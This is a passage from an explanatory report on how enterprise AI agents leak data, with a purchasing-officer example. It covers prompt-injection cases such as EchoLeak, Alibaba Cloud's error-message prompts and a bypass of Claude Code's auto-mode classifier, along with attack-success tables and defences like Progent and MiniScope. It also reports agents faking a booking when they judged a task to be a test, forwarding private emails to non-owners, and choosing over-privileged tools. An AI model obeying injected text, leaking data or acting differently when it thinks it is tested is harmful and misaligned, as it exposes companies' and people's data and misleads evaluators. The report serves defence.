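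Agents sometimes realise they are being tested and act differently. Baek and colleagues saw this rarely, and only in a flight-booking task, where one agent decided the website was a demonstration and made up a reservation. They would not have counted agents that noticed the test without saying so.

The biggest gap is that none of the three studies gave its tasks to people. A human assistant in a hurry might also forward the whole to-do list, and without a human score we can't tell how much worse the agents are. At least one comparison exists outside the laboratory, though it concerns code, not email. The security company GitGuardian looked for passwords and keys in code that developers had made public on GitHub in 2025. Code written with AI tools leaked them at about twice the rate of code written by people alone, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on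 GitHub* (2026). The tools may not be the whole cause, since people who rely on them may have less experience or work on projects with more keys to leak.

Most other field reports count exposures but not the tasks that went well. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public collections of code. They got there because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves the commands a user has approved, including any passwords in them. Like the 13,000 screenshots, these credentials show that ordinary use exposes company data through routes the simulated offices didn't include. To calculate a rate, an employer would need to know how many tasks its agents had carried out and what they had sent on each one.

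## Mapping what an agent can read, who can write to it and where it can send

The agents in the simulated offices leaked data without an attacker. An outside attacker can also cause a leak by writing something that an agent will later read. A company that wants to judge its exposure needs to know which sources each of its agents reads, who can write to those sources, and where the agent can send what it has read.

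### Why a model follows instructions in a web page

A model reads the officer's request, the contract and the supplier's price page as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Developers put markers between these parts and train models to give the user's words priority over a web page's. This training makes a model likely to respect that priority but doesn't guarantee it, so the model may still follow an instruction on the price page. Willison (2025) concludes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge how important an instruction is by where it came from.

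Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their commands and users' data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

Telling the agent to ignore every request in a document wouldn't work well either, because ordinary business documents are full of requests. The supplier's offer might ask customers to send questions to a new address, and an agent that ignored this would write to the wrong place. But the agent can't tell from the email alone whether the new address is genuine, so if it always complied, it would write to any address a stranger gave it.

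The officer can't solve this by being careful, because they may never see the text. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question from the employee, the instructions could make it put internal data into a web address, which the employee's software then loaded automatically. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

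Microsoft fixed the flaw. Willison lists more than a dozen other products and features where people had found similar flaws since April 2023, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly. They usually blocked the route through which data got out, but the model was still as easy to mislead as before.

The officer could add a sentence telling the agent to ignore instructions in anything it reads. That may help, but the agent receives that sentence in the same sequence of text as an attacker's instructions, and the attacker can phrase those in many ways.

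### How well current models resist

Developers test their models against injection and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's figures are the most detailed. The table combines results from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and from VentureBeat's accounts of the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 cards. The security firm Gray Swan supplied several of the tests.

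| Model and setting | Number of attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Opus 4.6, writing code | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, the same with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, writing code, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
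| Opus 5, browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The tests differ, so the rows don't form a single trend, but Gray Swan's general test gave 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack when writing code, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it was operating a screen. A buyer should therefore look for results that match the intended use, which for the purchasing officer is email and browsing.

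How often attacks succeed also depends on whose model the agent uses. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* reports that in May 2026, attacks on LivePI, a test of injection through outside content, succeeded 10.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models released in autumn continued the improvement, with one exception. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. But it warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow one kind of malicious instruction. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weakness as text that staff paste in themselves.

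A likely reason is that pasted text arrives in the user's own message, where the model normally gets its instructions. Whatever the cause, an officer doesn't necessarily make the task safer by pasting in the supplier's email instead of letting the agent fetch it.

### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

An attacker can try more than once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios are hard to break however often someone tries.

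Attackers can also try many times. Suppose only one malicious email in 1,000 works against a model, and a company has 1,000 employees whose agents read incoming mail. An attacker who sent one email to each employee would have a 63% chance that at least one worked.

The true attack success rate can be above zero even when the measured rate is zero. If Opus 5's 129 browsing scenarios were independent trials, no successful attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. This also assumes that real attacks resemble the ones in the test.

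Good results in a security test may not carry over to other attacks. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a safety classifier replaces the prompts that ask a person to approve each action. Anthropic hired a vendor to test it with Opus 5, using 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, then targeted that set-up. The user only asked for a summary of a website, and the agent ran the attacker's code in 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. The vendor's result was correct for the attacks it used.

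*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against injection with adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the defence in place. The attacks got past many of the defences. A fixed set of old attacks can't reveal that weakness, because nobody designed them to beat the new defence.

Real attackers have disadvantages that testers don't. They often don't know which model a company uses or what standing instructions the model has, they may not learn why an attempt failed, and a thousand odd emails might attract attention. So the laboratory rates could overstate the danger to an ordinary company, and a resistant model is well worth having. But the company still needs a map of the agent's data flows to know what a single successful attack would give the attacker.

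### Drawing the map

The map can be a spreadsheet. Someone who knows the company's systems should be able to fill it in as follows:

1. List every agent in use, including those that employees have built.
2. For each agent, list the sources.
3. Beside each source, write down who can add text to it, and whether it holds private data.
4. List the sinks.
5. Enter the agent's memory as a source of its own.
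6. Mark each path that leads from private data to a sink outside the company.

Finding out what an agent can read is harder than it sounds, because even the employee who built it may not know exactly. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a September survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers by the firm Clutch. Of these, 64% had tried to build their own agent, and nearly all who tried had succeeded. Among those builders, 91% said their agents could reach company data, most often data about customers. About a quarter of employees didn't claim to know exactly what their agents could reach. The 64% seems high for an ordinary workforce, so an employer shouldn't assume it applies to its own staff.

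Asking employees what agents they have built is a start, particularly if they won't get into trouble for answering. An administrator can also look for agents in the list of outside apps that have access to the company's mail and files. The list won't show agents that run on an employee's own computer and read only the files there.

For each agent, the inventory should list its add-ons and who made them. A malicious add-on doesn't need to trick the model, because it can copy the data itself. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 42,447 agent add-ons, known as "skills", that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Most of these vulnerabilities are presumably accidental, but attackers can still exploit them.

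#### Who can write to a source

Customers can write to a company's customer database, because a support ticket in it contains whatever the customer typed. People tend to miss this when they fill in this column because they think of who owns the system, so they write "us". RK (2026) points out in *AI agents are exposing a security gap* that an attacker doesn't need access to the model, only to something the model will eventually read, such as a PDF, an email signature or a product review.

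A source can also carry instructions from a company the user has good reason to trust. In December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, which customers use to manage their rented computers and databases, had returned errors with instructions for the AI agent running it. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to send back the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions, none of which the developer's queries needed.

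Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such prompts. It called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would no longer send countermeasures in that form. The developer supplied no data, and there is no evidence that any agent did, though the company hasn't said whether it received any. The developer had also checked the connection's security certificate and found it valid, which established where the text came from but not whether an agent should follow its instructions. Most people drawing a map would have marked this source as safe, so error messages and other replies from tools belong on the list too.

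The column should also name anyone who can message the agent directly. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, chat access and file storage, and let twenty AI researchers try to break them over two weeks. In one test, an agent called Jarvis managed a mailbox where the team had planted the Social Security number and bank details of an invented owner. Jarvis refused when someone other than the owner asked for the Social Security number in the email, but forwarded the whole email unredacted when asked to.

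Another agent, Ash, gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. The researcher had claimed to be short of time and asked for the list in a precise format, as if the request were a technical fix. Both agents made their mistakes without being given hidden instructions. They also refused some of the other attacks, and the study doesn't give failure rates, so an employer can't use it to estimate how often this would happen.

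Whether Jarvis refused depended on how the person worded the request, although the data was the same both times. An instruction such as "never give out Social Security numbers" could fail in the same way. The agent had legitimate access to the mailbox, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. On the map, a shared chat channel where anyone can reach an agent is a source that everyone in the channel can write to.

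#### Where data can leave

An agent can send data out by browsing the web as well as by email. To fetch a page, it sends a request to somebody else's server, and it can put data in the address it writes. This is easier to miss than outgoing email because people think of browsing as reading. Search queries can also give data away, as the tests of research agents showed. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a way to send data out, including one that only loads an image. He also counts links that the agent offers the user to click.

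Memory needs its own line because it connects tasks that otherwise look separate. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a private budget in one session and repeats it to a different user in another. A hostile instruction could persist between sessions in the same way.

### The purchasing agent's map

The officer's agent has four sources: the mailbox, the shared drive, the web and its own memory. Its two sinks are outgoing email and web requests.

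| Source | Who can add text | Private data? | Path to outgoing email | Path to a web request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone with the officer's address | Yes | Risky | Risky |
| Shared drive | Colleagues, and outsiders whose documents they save | Yes, including the memo | Risky | Risky |
| Web | Anyone who can publish a page, including the supplier | No | – | – |
| Memory | The agent, from anything it has read before | Yes, after its first task with private data | Risky | Risky |

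Three sources hold private data and each leads to two sinks, so there are six risky paths. The web adds none because its content is already public, but outsiders can write instructions there, or in the mailbox, to send data down those six paths. Their text can also reach the drive and the memory if a colleague or the agent puts it there.

The company can now see what it would gain by taking something away from the agent, and what the officer would have to do instead.

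| Change | Risky paths left | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Switch memory off | 4 | None, for a single task like this one |
| Take away the mailbox | 4 | The officer finds the offer and pastes it in |
| Take away the drive | 4 | The officer finds the contract and pastes it in |
| Let the agent draft emails but not send them | 3 | The officer reads the draft and sends it |
| Take away the web | 3 | The officer pastes in the price page |
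| Limit the drive to a folder with the contract | 6 | None, if someone sets up the folder |
| Block all text written by outsiders | 6 | Impossible: the supplier wrote the offer and the price page |

The fourth row probably offers the best trade-off. It removes half the paths and takes the officer only a minute, and the officer would want to read an email to a supplier anyway. Removing web access eliminates just as many paths but gives the officer more work.

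Counting paths helps to find them, but someone still has to ask what could travel along each one. Limiting the agent's drive access to the folder leaves all six paths open, because contracts are private too, but it keeps the agent away from the memo unless somebody has also emailed it to the officer. A company worried about the memo should choose this restriction over switching off memory, even though only switching off memory lowers the count.

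The company can combine changes to eliminate all unsupervised paths and still have the agent do most of the work. One session of the agent visits the price page but has no access to the mailbox, the drive or any memory. It passes the prices to a second session, which reads the offer and the contract and drafts the email but can't browse or send. The officer then checks the draft.

The second session still has to treat those prices as text from the supplier. RK warns that when one agent summarises an untrusted document for another, an outsider can influence the second agent through the summary. A hidden instruction could distort the comparison or add text to the draft, but nothing would leave until the officer pressed send.

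When a job needs a path to stay open, software can check labels on the data before it leaves or limit the web addresses the agent can reach.

### Two rules for a quick check

A company with hundreds of agents can't map them all in a week. Two rules of thumb from 2025 help it decide which are urgent.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that combines all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it. Willison advises users to avoid the combination because nobody knows how to stop prompt injection with complete reliability. Vendors sell filters that they claim catch, for example, 95% of attacks, but Willison calls that "very much a failing grade" in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

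The advice is mainly for people who combine tools themselves. A vendor can fix a security flaw in its own product, but no vendor is responsible for the combination of one firm's mailbox connector with another firm's browser. Sometimes a single connector creates the same risk. Willison describes one for GitHub that could read public comments from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

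Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The third property is wider than Willison's because an injected instruction can do damage without stealing anything, for example by deleting records. Meta argues that the rule limits the harm even when the model follows an injected instruction, because the agent lacks one of the three properties.

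The purchasing officer's agent has all three properties and fails both tests. Meta describes a similar case, an email assistant, and offers three fixes. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, have no access to private data, or send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

The officer can't fully block text from outsiders, because even a trusted supplier's email is an outsider's text. Cutting off the agent's access to private data would leave it without the contract. Restricting where the agent can send works only in part. A list of trusted recipients would stop it from writing to an unknown thief, but the supplier has to be on that list, and the supplier would profit most from knowing the company's maximum price. The remaining option is to check the draft before the agent sends it.

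Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change during a session. The agent can start on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. Splitting the work into two sessions follows the same logic.

### What the two rules let through

Suppose the company let the agent read only documents written by employees, then asked it to email the supplier. The agent would now pass both tests, but it could still put the maximum price from the memo in the email, because accidental leaks like those in the simulated offices can happen without hostile content.

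Both rules target injection, and Meta says its rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive access. Qu and colleagues explain that such mistakes are hard to catch by looking at actions alone, because sensitive data can cross a boundary even when every tool call fits what the user wanted. The officer asked for an email to the supplier, and the agent sent one, so only the contents were wrong. In Clutch's survey, 49% of employees said an agent had sent something it shouldn't have. The survey doesn't separate attacks from accidents, but most of those cases probably didn't involve an attacker.

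Willison's rule covers only external communication, so it doesn't address leaks inside the company, such as an agent quoting a salary from the drive in a message to the wrong colleague. A company with sensitive internal boundaries should add internal recipients to its map as sinks and note what each group may see. The purchasing agent's map would then have more than six paths.

A rule that applies to one session at a time can fail when an agent keeps memory between sessions. An agent might read the memo on Monday, with no web access, and save the maximum price as a useful fact. On Tuesday it might browse the web without access to the drive. If nobody counts the memory, each session has only two of Meta's properties, but the agent could still include the price in Tuesday's search query.

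Finally, an outsider can influence an agent without giving it any instruction. Qu and colleagues give the example of a research paper that gets a better review from an AI reviewer by describing itself as widely regarded by experts as the best in its field. A supplier's price page could do the same by confidently claiming to be the cheapest on the market, and the officer might get a worse comparison. A filter looking for commands would find none, and limits on what the agent can send wouldn't help because no data would leave. The officer has to compare the prices with another supplier's.

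## Setting the agent's permissions

All six risky paths on the purchasing agent's map exist because the agent can do whatever the officer can do with mail, files and the web. The company could give the agent less access, but it has to decide whose access the agent will use before it decides which folders and tools to allow.

### Borrowed access or a separate identity

An agent with borrowed access acts as the officer. It can open all 60,000 items, and the logs record its actions under the officer's name. Borrowed access takes almost no work to set up, and it keeps the agent out of files the officer can't open, such as the payroll.

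An agent with a separate identity has its own account, as a temporary worker would, and the officer delegates some access to it. The company can then give the agent less access than the officer has, tell the two apart in its records, and revoke the agent's access without affecting the officer's. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and a narrow role can read or change more sensitive data than anyone intended. The drawback is that someone has to create and maintain these accounts.

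A separate account is the more dangerous choice if its access is broad. Suppose the whole purchasing department shares one agent whose account can open every buyer's files. Any buyer could then ask it for a file that only a colleague should see. The company can prevent this by requiring both the person asking and the agent's account to have permission to open the file. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, similarly describes a grant in which the user delegates part of their authority under stated conditions and the organisation's policy sets the outer limit.

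Old filing mistakes also matter more when an agent uses an employee's access. Shared drives tend to collect files that more people can open than need to, because someone once shared a folder with the whole company to save time. This often did little harm, since an employee had to suspect a file existed and go looking for it. An agent searches the drive on almost every task and reads whatever looks relevant, so the contents of a misfiled document could end up in an email within the agent's first week.

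It is therefore worth tidying up the drive before connecting an agent, but this wouldn't protect the memo, because the officer is supposed to be able to open it.

### How a delegated grant works

Most connectors that delegate access use OAuth, a standard that lets one piece of software use an account on another service without learning the password. A grant goes through five stages:

1. The agent's software identifies itself to the service, and the officer signs in on the service's own page.
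2. The service shows the officer which scopes the software wants. A scope is a named set of operations, such as reading files.
3. If the officer agrees, the service issues an access token, a string of characters that the software attaches to every later request. The service checks the token each time.
4. The token expires. The software may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without asking the officer again.
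5. The officer or an administrator revokes the grant when the agent no longer needs it.

The officer can usually accept or refuse the scopes at the second stage but can't rewrite them. At the fourth stage, access can continue long after a one-hour access token expires, because a refresh token can keep the grant going.

Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking an agent's permissions can block future reads but doesn't remove what the agent has already stored, cancel a request that another service is already carrying out, or recall information from a recipient.

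### What the Model Context Protocol leaves open

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the standard's July version, applies OAuth to connectors. When an agent's software contacts a server without a token, the server refuses the request and indicates where to get one. It should also name the scopes the request needs. The user approves them in a browser. The resulting token works only for that server. Each server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass tokens on. These rules stop a careless or hostile server from reusing the officer's token elsewhere.

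But authorisation is optional in the protocol, and these rules cover only connections over the web. A server on the officer's own computer takes its credentials from that computer. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) points out that the protocol also doesn't govern how a server signs in to the services behind it. The officer could therefore approve a narrow scope for a connector whose server has full access to the file store, and would then depend on the server to enforce that scope.

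The scopes are often too coarse for a single task. The specification's examples are "files:read" and "files:write". A server's developers could define a scope for one folder, but "files:read" would authorize the agent to open all 40,000 files.

Access also tends to grow during a grant. If the agent needs a scope it doesn't have, its software requests the new one along with all those it requested before. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects this to long tasks, which may need more privileges as new information arrives. WorkOS illustrates the risk with an agent that tries to delete a production database using an administrator's scope the user granted three hours earlier. The request goes through because the token is valid.

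### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its access on behalf of someone who has less. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after a user told a compiler to write some output to the system's billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) attributes such failures to systems that treat naming a thing as having a right to it.

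The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, apply the idea to purchasing in a hypothetical scenario in their guidance. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not have done directly, and no alert goes off because these actions look like a trusted agent's normal work in the logs.

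Another example in the same guidance involves a malicious insider rather than an outside attacker. The insider asks an update agent to install a security patch on every device and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't have permission to delete the logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them.

Letting the agent borrow the purchasing officer's access doesn't protect the officer from this, because the supplier may be steering the agent through a line on its price page. The supplier could then use the agent to reach the shared drive, which the supplier can't open itself.

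Many developers try to control agents by choosing which tools the agents can use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* audited several common agent frameworks and found that they provided this kind of control but by default didn't check whether each call was authorised. An agent allowed to send email could therefore send any email to anyone.

### Progent: rules on each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built Progent, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids the use of a tool and can set conditions on the details of the call (its arguments), such as the recipient of an email. If no rule matches, the program blocks the call. A language model writes the rules for each task but does not check the calls.

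In their example, a user asks an agent to do the week's tasks listed in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow messages only to that user. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The rules don't allow the agent to send email, so its attempt to forward the inbox fails and it finishes the summary.

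The attacker's email might also fool the model that writes the rules. To guard against this, Progent compares each new set of rules with the old one. If the new rules allow only tool calls that the old rules already allowed, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. A logic solver makes the comparison, so persuasive wording has no effect on the result. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of changes were expansions.

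| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, every expansion approved automatically | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, rules fixed at the start | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviewing the rules | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB, every expansion approved automatically | 70.3% | 3.9% |

AgentDojo and ASB are sets of simulated tasks with injected instructions. The agents completed about as many of their assigned tasks with Progent as without it. Approving every expansion of the agent's permissions imitates a careless user, so the 1.0% comes from a fairly tough test. Most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything from outside. This is encouraging for routine tasks, where a company can predict what the agent will need.

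These tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. Newer models resist injection better on their own, but Progent still cut the attack success rate for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The officer can learn less about the memo from these results. In the AgentDojo tests, the rules let agents use ordinary read-only tools freely, so the tests measured whether Progent stopped harmful actions, not whether it stopped agents from reading too much. Shi and colleagues also say that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within what the task requires. If a rule lets the agent email the supplier without restricting the text, it also allows an email containing the maximum price.

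A company can add fixed rules that no task can override. For example, it could bar all purchasing agents from opening the folder where buyers keep their negotiating limits. That would keep the agent from reading the memo, whatever the officer or the supplier wrote, as long as the memo stayed in that folder.

### MiniScope: choosing permissions for a plan

Progent needs new rules for each task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already offer. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which scopes would permit each call, then chooses the set with the lowest total weight that includes at least one sufficient scope for every call. A scope's weight depends on how many operations it permits. In symbols, MiniScope minimises Σ weight(*s*)·*xₛ*, where *xₛ* is 1 if scope *s* is in the set and 0 if not.

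MiniScope then asks the user to grant any missing permissions, either once, for the session, or permanently. It stores the real credentials and gives the agent a session token instead, so calls outside the granted scopes never reach the service.

Picking the smallest set of scopes by eye is hard because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, software can get permission for 24 of the 37 operations in more than one way, and the names don't reliably show which scope is broader. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the smallest set only 70% to 83% of the time. Agents can also choose tools with more privilege than necessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents did so in over 30% of cases.

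Zhu and colleagues also checked nine connectors for ChatGPT and Claude in late 2025 and found that six requested more permissions than their tools needed. The actions in ChatGPT's Gmail connector were all read-only, but it requested permissions covering 50 operations, including changing and deleting email, when 32 would have been enough. The connectors may have changed since then.

MiniScope made tasks take only 1% to 6% longer. But in a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, 18% to 60% of the requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the user was.

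MiniScope can't limit an agent more finely than the service's own scopes allow. In one of the researchers' examples, an email tells the agent to delete the message after replying. Deleting needs a new permission, so the user sees the request and can refuse. But if the email told the agent to copy a stranger on the reply, the user would see no request, because the agent already had permission to send. For the officer, the smallest scope that lets the agent read one email may also let it read all 20,000.

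The least permissive set also depends on how access is measured. Counting operations treats deleting an email as no worse than listing a folder. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one best set. If two sets are both sufficient and neither contains the other, someone has to decide which kind of access is worse for the company.

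Limiting an agent to the permissions its plan requires still grants too much access if the plan uses more data than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for the same report, one that processes approved records locally and one that sends a broader dataset to an outside service. If the agent chooses the second plan, a program that trims its permissions afterward can't prevent the extra exposure that the first plan would have avoided. Similarly, an agent that starts by searching the whole drive needs access to all of it, even if it could have started in the supplier's folder and needed less.

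Their survey also sets out what each kind of control depends on. A buyer can turn these conditions into questions for a vendor.

| Control | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Rules that people write, or that software derives from the task | The rules match what the user meant, and the software can observe the facts they mention |
| Choosing permissions for a plan, as MiniScope does | The service offers fine enough permissions, and a modest plan is available |
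| Checking calls and arguments, as Progent does | Only an authorised party can widen the rules, and the tools do what the rules assume |
| Keeping credentials away from the agent, as MiniScope also does | Every request passes through the program that holds them |
| Revoking access during a task | Every part of the system learns of the change |

### How permissions go wrong over time

Outside vendors write most connectors and can change what their tools do after a company has approved them. A July 2026 study, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, followed 2,517 connectors for six weeks from mid-May and found that 931 of them (37%) changed. Vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use and rewrote 1,127 of the descriptions that models use to choose a tool.

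The 37% includes many changes that were probably harmless, and PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it has a reason to lead with the largest number. Only 21 connectors, fewer than 1%, went from read-only to being able to create, edit or delete content. But some popular connectors changed a lot. Dropbox's, for example, went from eight tools, none of which could delete or overwrite data, to 24, including four that could.

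PromptArmor reports that such changes rarely came with a notice or a new request for consent. A broad scope makes this easy, because if the officer approved access to all files in May, the vendor can add new tools under the same approval in June. Approving a connector can also mean approving companies that nobody has reviewed. According to PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, 189 of Claude's 487 connectors appeared to send requests to a second AI service.

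Administrators can switch connectors off, and in some products they can also control individual tools. In those products, they should approve tools by name and leave new ones off until someone has looked at them.

Permissions can also become outdated without any change by a vendor. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check an agent's rights only at start-up and keep relying on the result. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping access minimal over time. An agent might properly use the drive in March and still have access to it in November, when it no longer needs it.

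A valid token doesn't show how much of a permission the agent has already used. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two other agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company gets two items. The same can happen if an agent repeats an order because the confirmation was slow.

### A grant for the renewal

Here is the purchasing officer's full access beside a grant that fits the task:

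| What the agent gets | Full access | Grant for the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Email to read | 20,000 emails | The thread containing the offer |
| Files to read | 40,000 files | One folder containing the contract |
| Websites | Any | The supplier's |
| Outgoing email | To anyone | A message to the supplier only |
| Access for any agents it starts | All of the above | None |
| Duration | Until someone disconnects it | Until the task ends |

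If the thread has eight messages and the folder has four files, the agent can read 12 internal items instead of 60,000. At ten seconds each, the officer could check all 12 in two minutes, while checking 60,000 would take about 167 hours.

The company can do this without a research system by giving the agent its own account, sharing one folder with that account, and forwarding the thread to the agent's mailbox. "Read files" is then a narrow permission, because the account has only four files to read. This is the strongest practical argument for a separate identity. To limit the recipient and the website, the company also needs to check the arguments of each call, as Progent does.

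*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends limiting how much data each tool returns. For example, the mail tool could leave out attachments or remove sensitive fields before the model sees them.

When nobody knows in advance which items a task needs, Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited search first and the work afterwards. The agent could see the sender, subject and date of emails from the supplier, and the names of files in the purchasing folders, but not the contents of either. The officer would then pick the thread and the contract from a short list. File names can also reveal sensitive information, so the list shouldn't stay in a session that can send email.

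The officer can grant access to the company's mail and files but can't consent on behalf of the supplier's website. Amazon took this position against Perplexity, whose AI browser, Comet, shops on Amazon for its users. After Amazon sent a letter telling Perplexity to stop, a federal judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems on 9 March 2026, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit court of appeals suspended that order, then threw it out on 4 August. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal anti-hacking law, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt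 to restore the ban on 10 September. The case now goes back to the lower court. The ruling covers a preliminary order on particular facts and doesn't mean that a website has agreed to receive agents. A supplier may still forbid them in its terms or block them, so the company should check before adding the site to a grant.

### What permissions leave undecided

For the renewal, the agent has permission to read the contract and to email the supplier. These permissions leave unclear whether it may email the supplier all or part of the contract. The supplier already has the signed text, but the copy in the folder might include a colleague's comments on which clauses the company would give up.

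Zhou and Zhang show how easily a system can lose this kind of limit. A user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system records the content and recipient correctly. But it then issues the agent a credential that covers sending mail in general, so the mail service would accept the credential and deliver any message to anyone.

Restoring the limit on the recipient would stop the summary from going to anyone but Alice, but it wouldn't help the officer, whose agent is meant to write to the supplier. Suppose a colleague replied in the thread, "we can go to 8% more if they push", and the agent included this in its email to the supplier. The grant covers both the thread and the supplier's address, so a check on the call's arguments would treat the message as an ordinary email to an approved recipient. To block the disclosure, the software would have to track that the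 information came from an internal message, even after the agent had reworded it.

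## Tracking where information may flow

When the purchasing agent emails the supplier, permissions can't stop it from repeating a colleague's remark about paying 8% more. Information-flow control is one way to prevent this. Software labels each piece of data by who may see it and how much it is trusted, keeps the label attached when a model rewords the data, and checks the label before the data is used or sent.

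*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces the idea to work from the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula's 1973 rule protects secrets by forbidding sensitive data from flowing to a destination that isn't authorised to receive it. In 1976, Dorothy Denning showed how to put labels in a mathematical order called a lattice, so that a program can work out whether a flow is allowed without understanding the data. Biba's rule followed in 1977 and protects actions, since data of low trust must not influence anything that requires higher trust.

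### How labels combine

Suppose each label has two parts: *R*, the set of people who may read the data, and *t*, its level of trust. When a model produces something from two inputs, the result gets this label:

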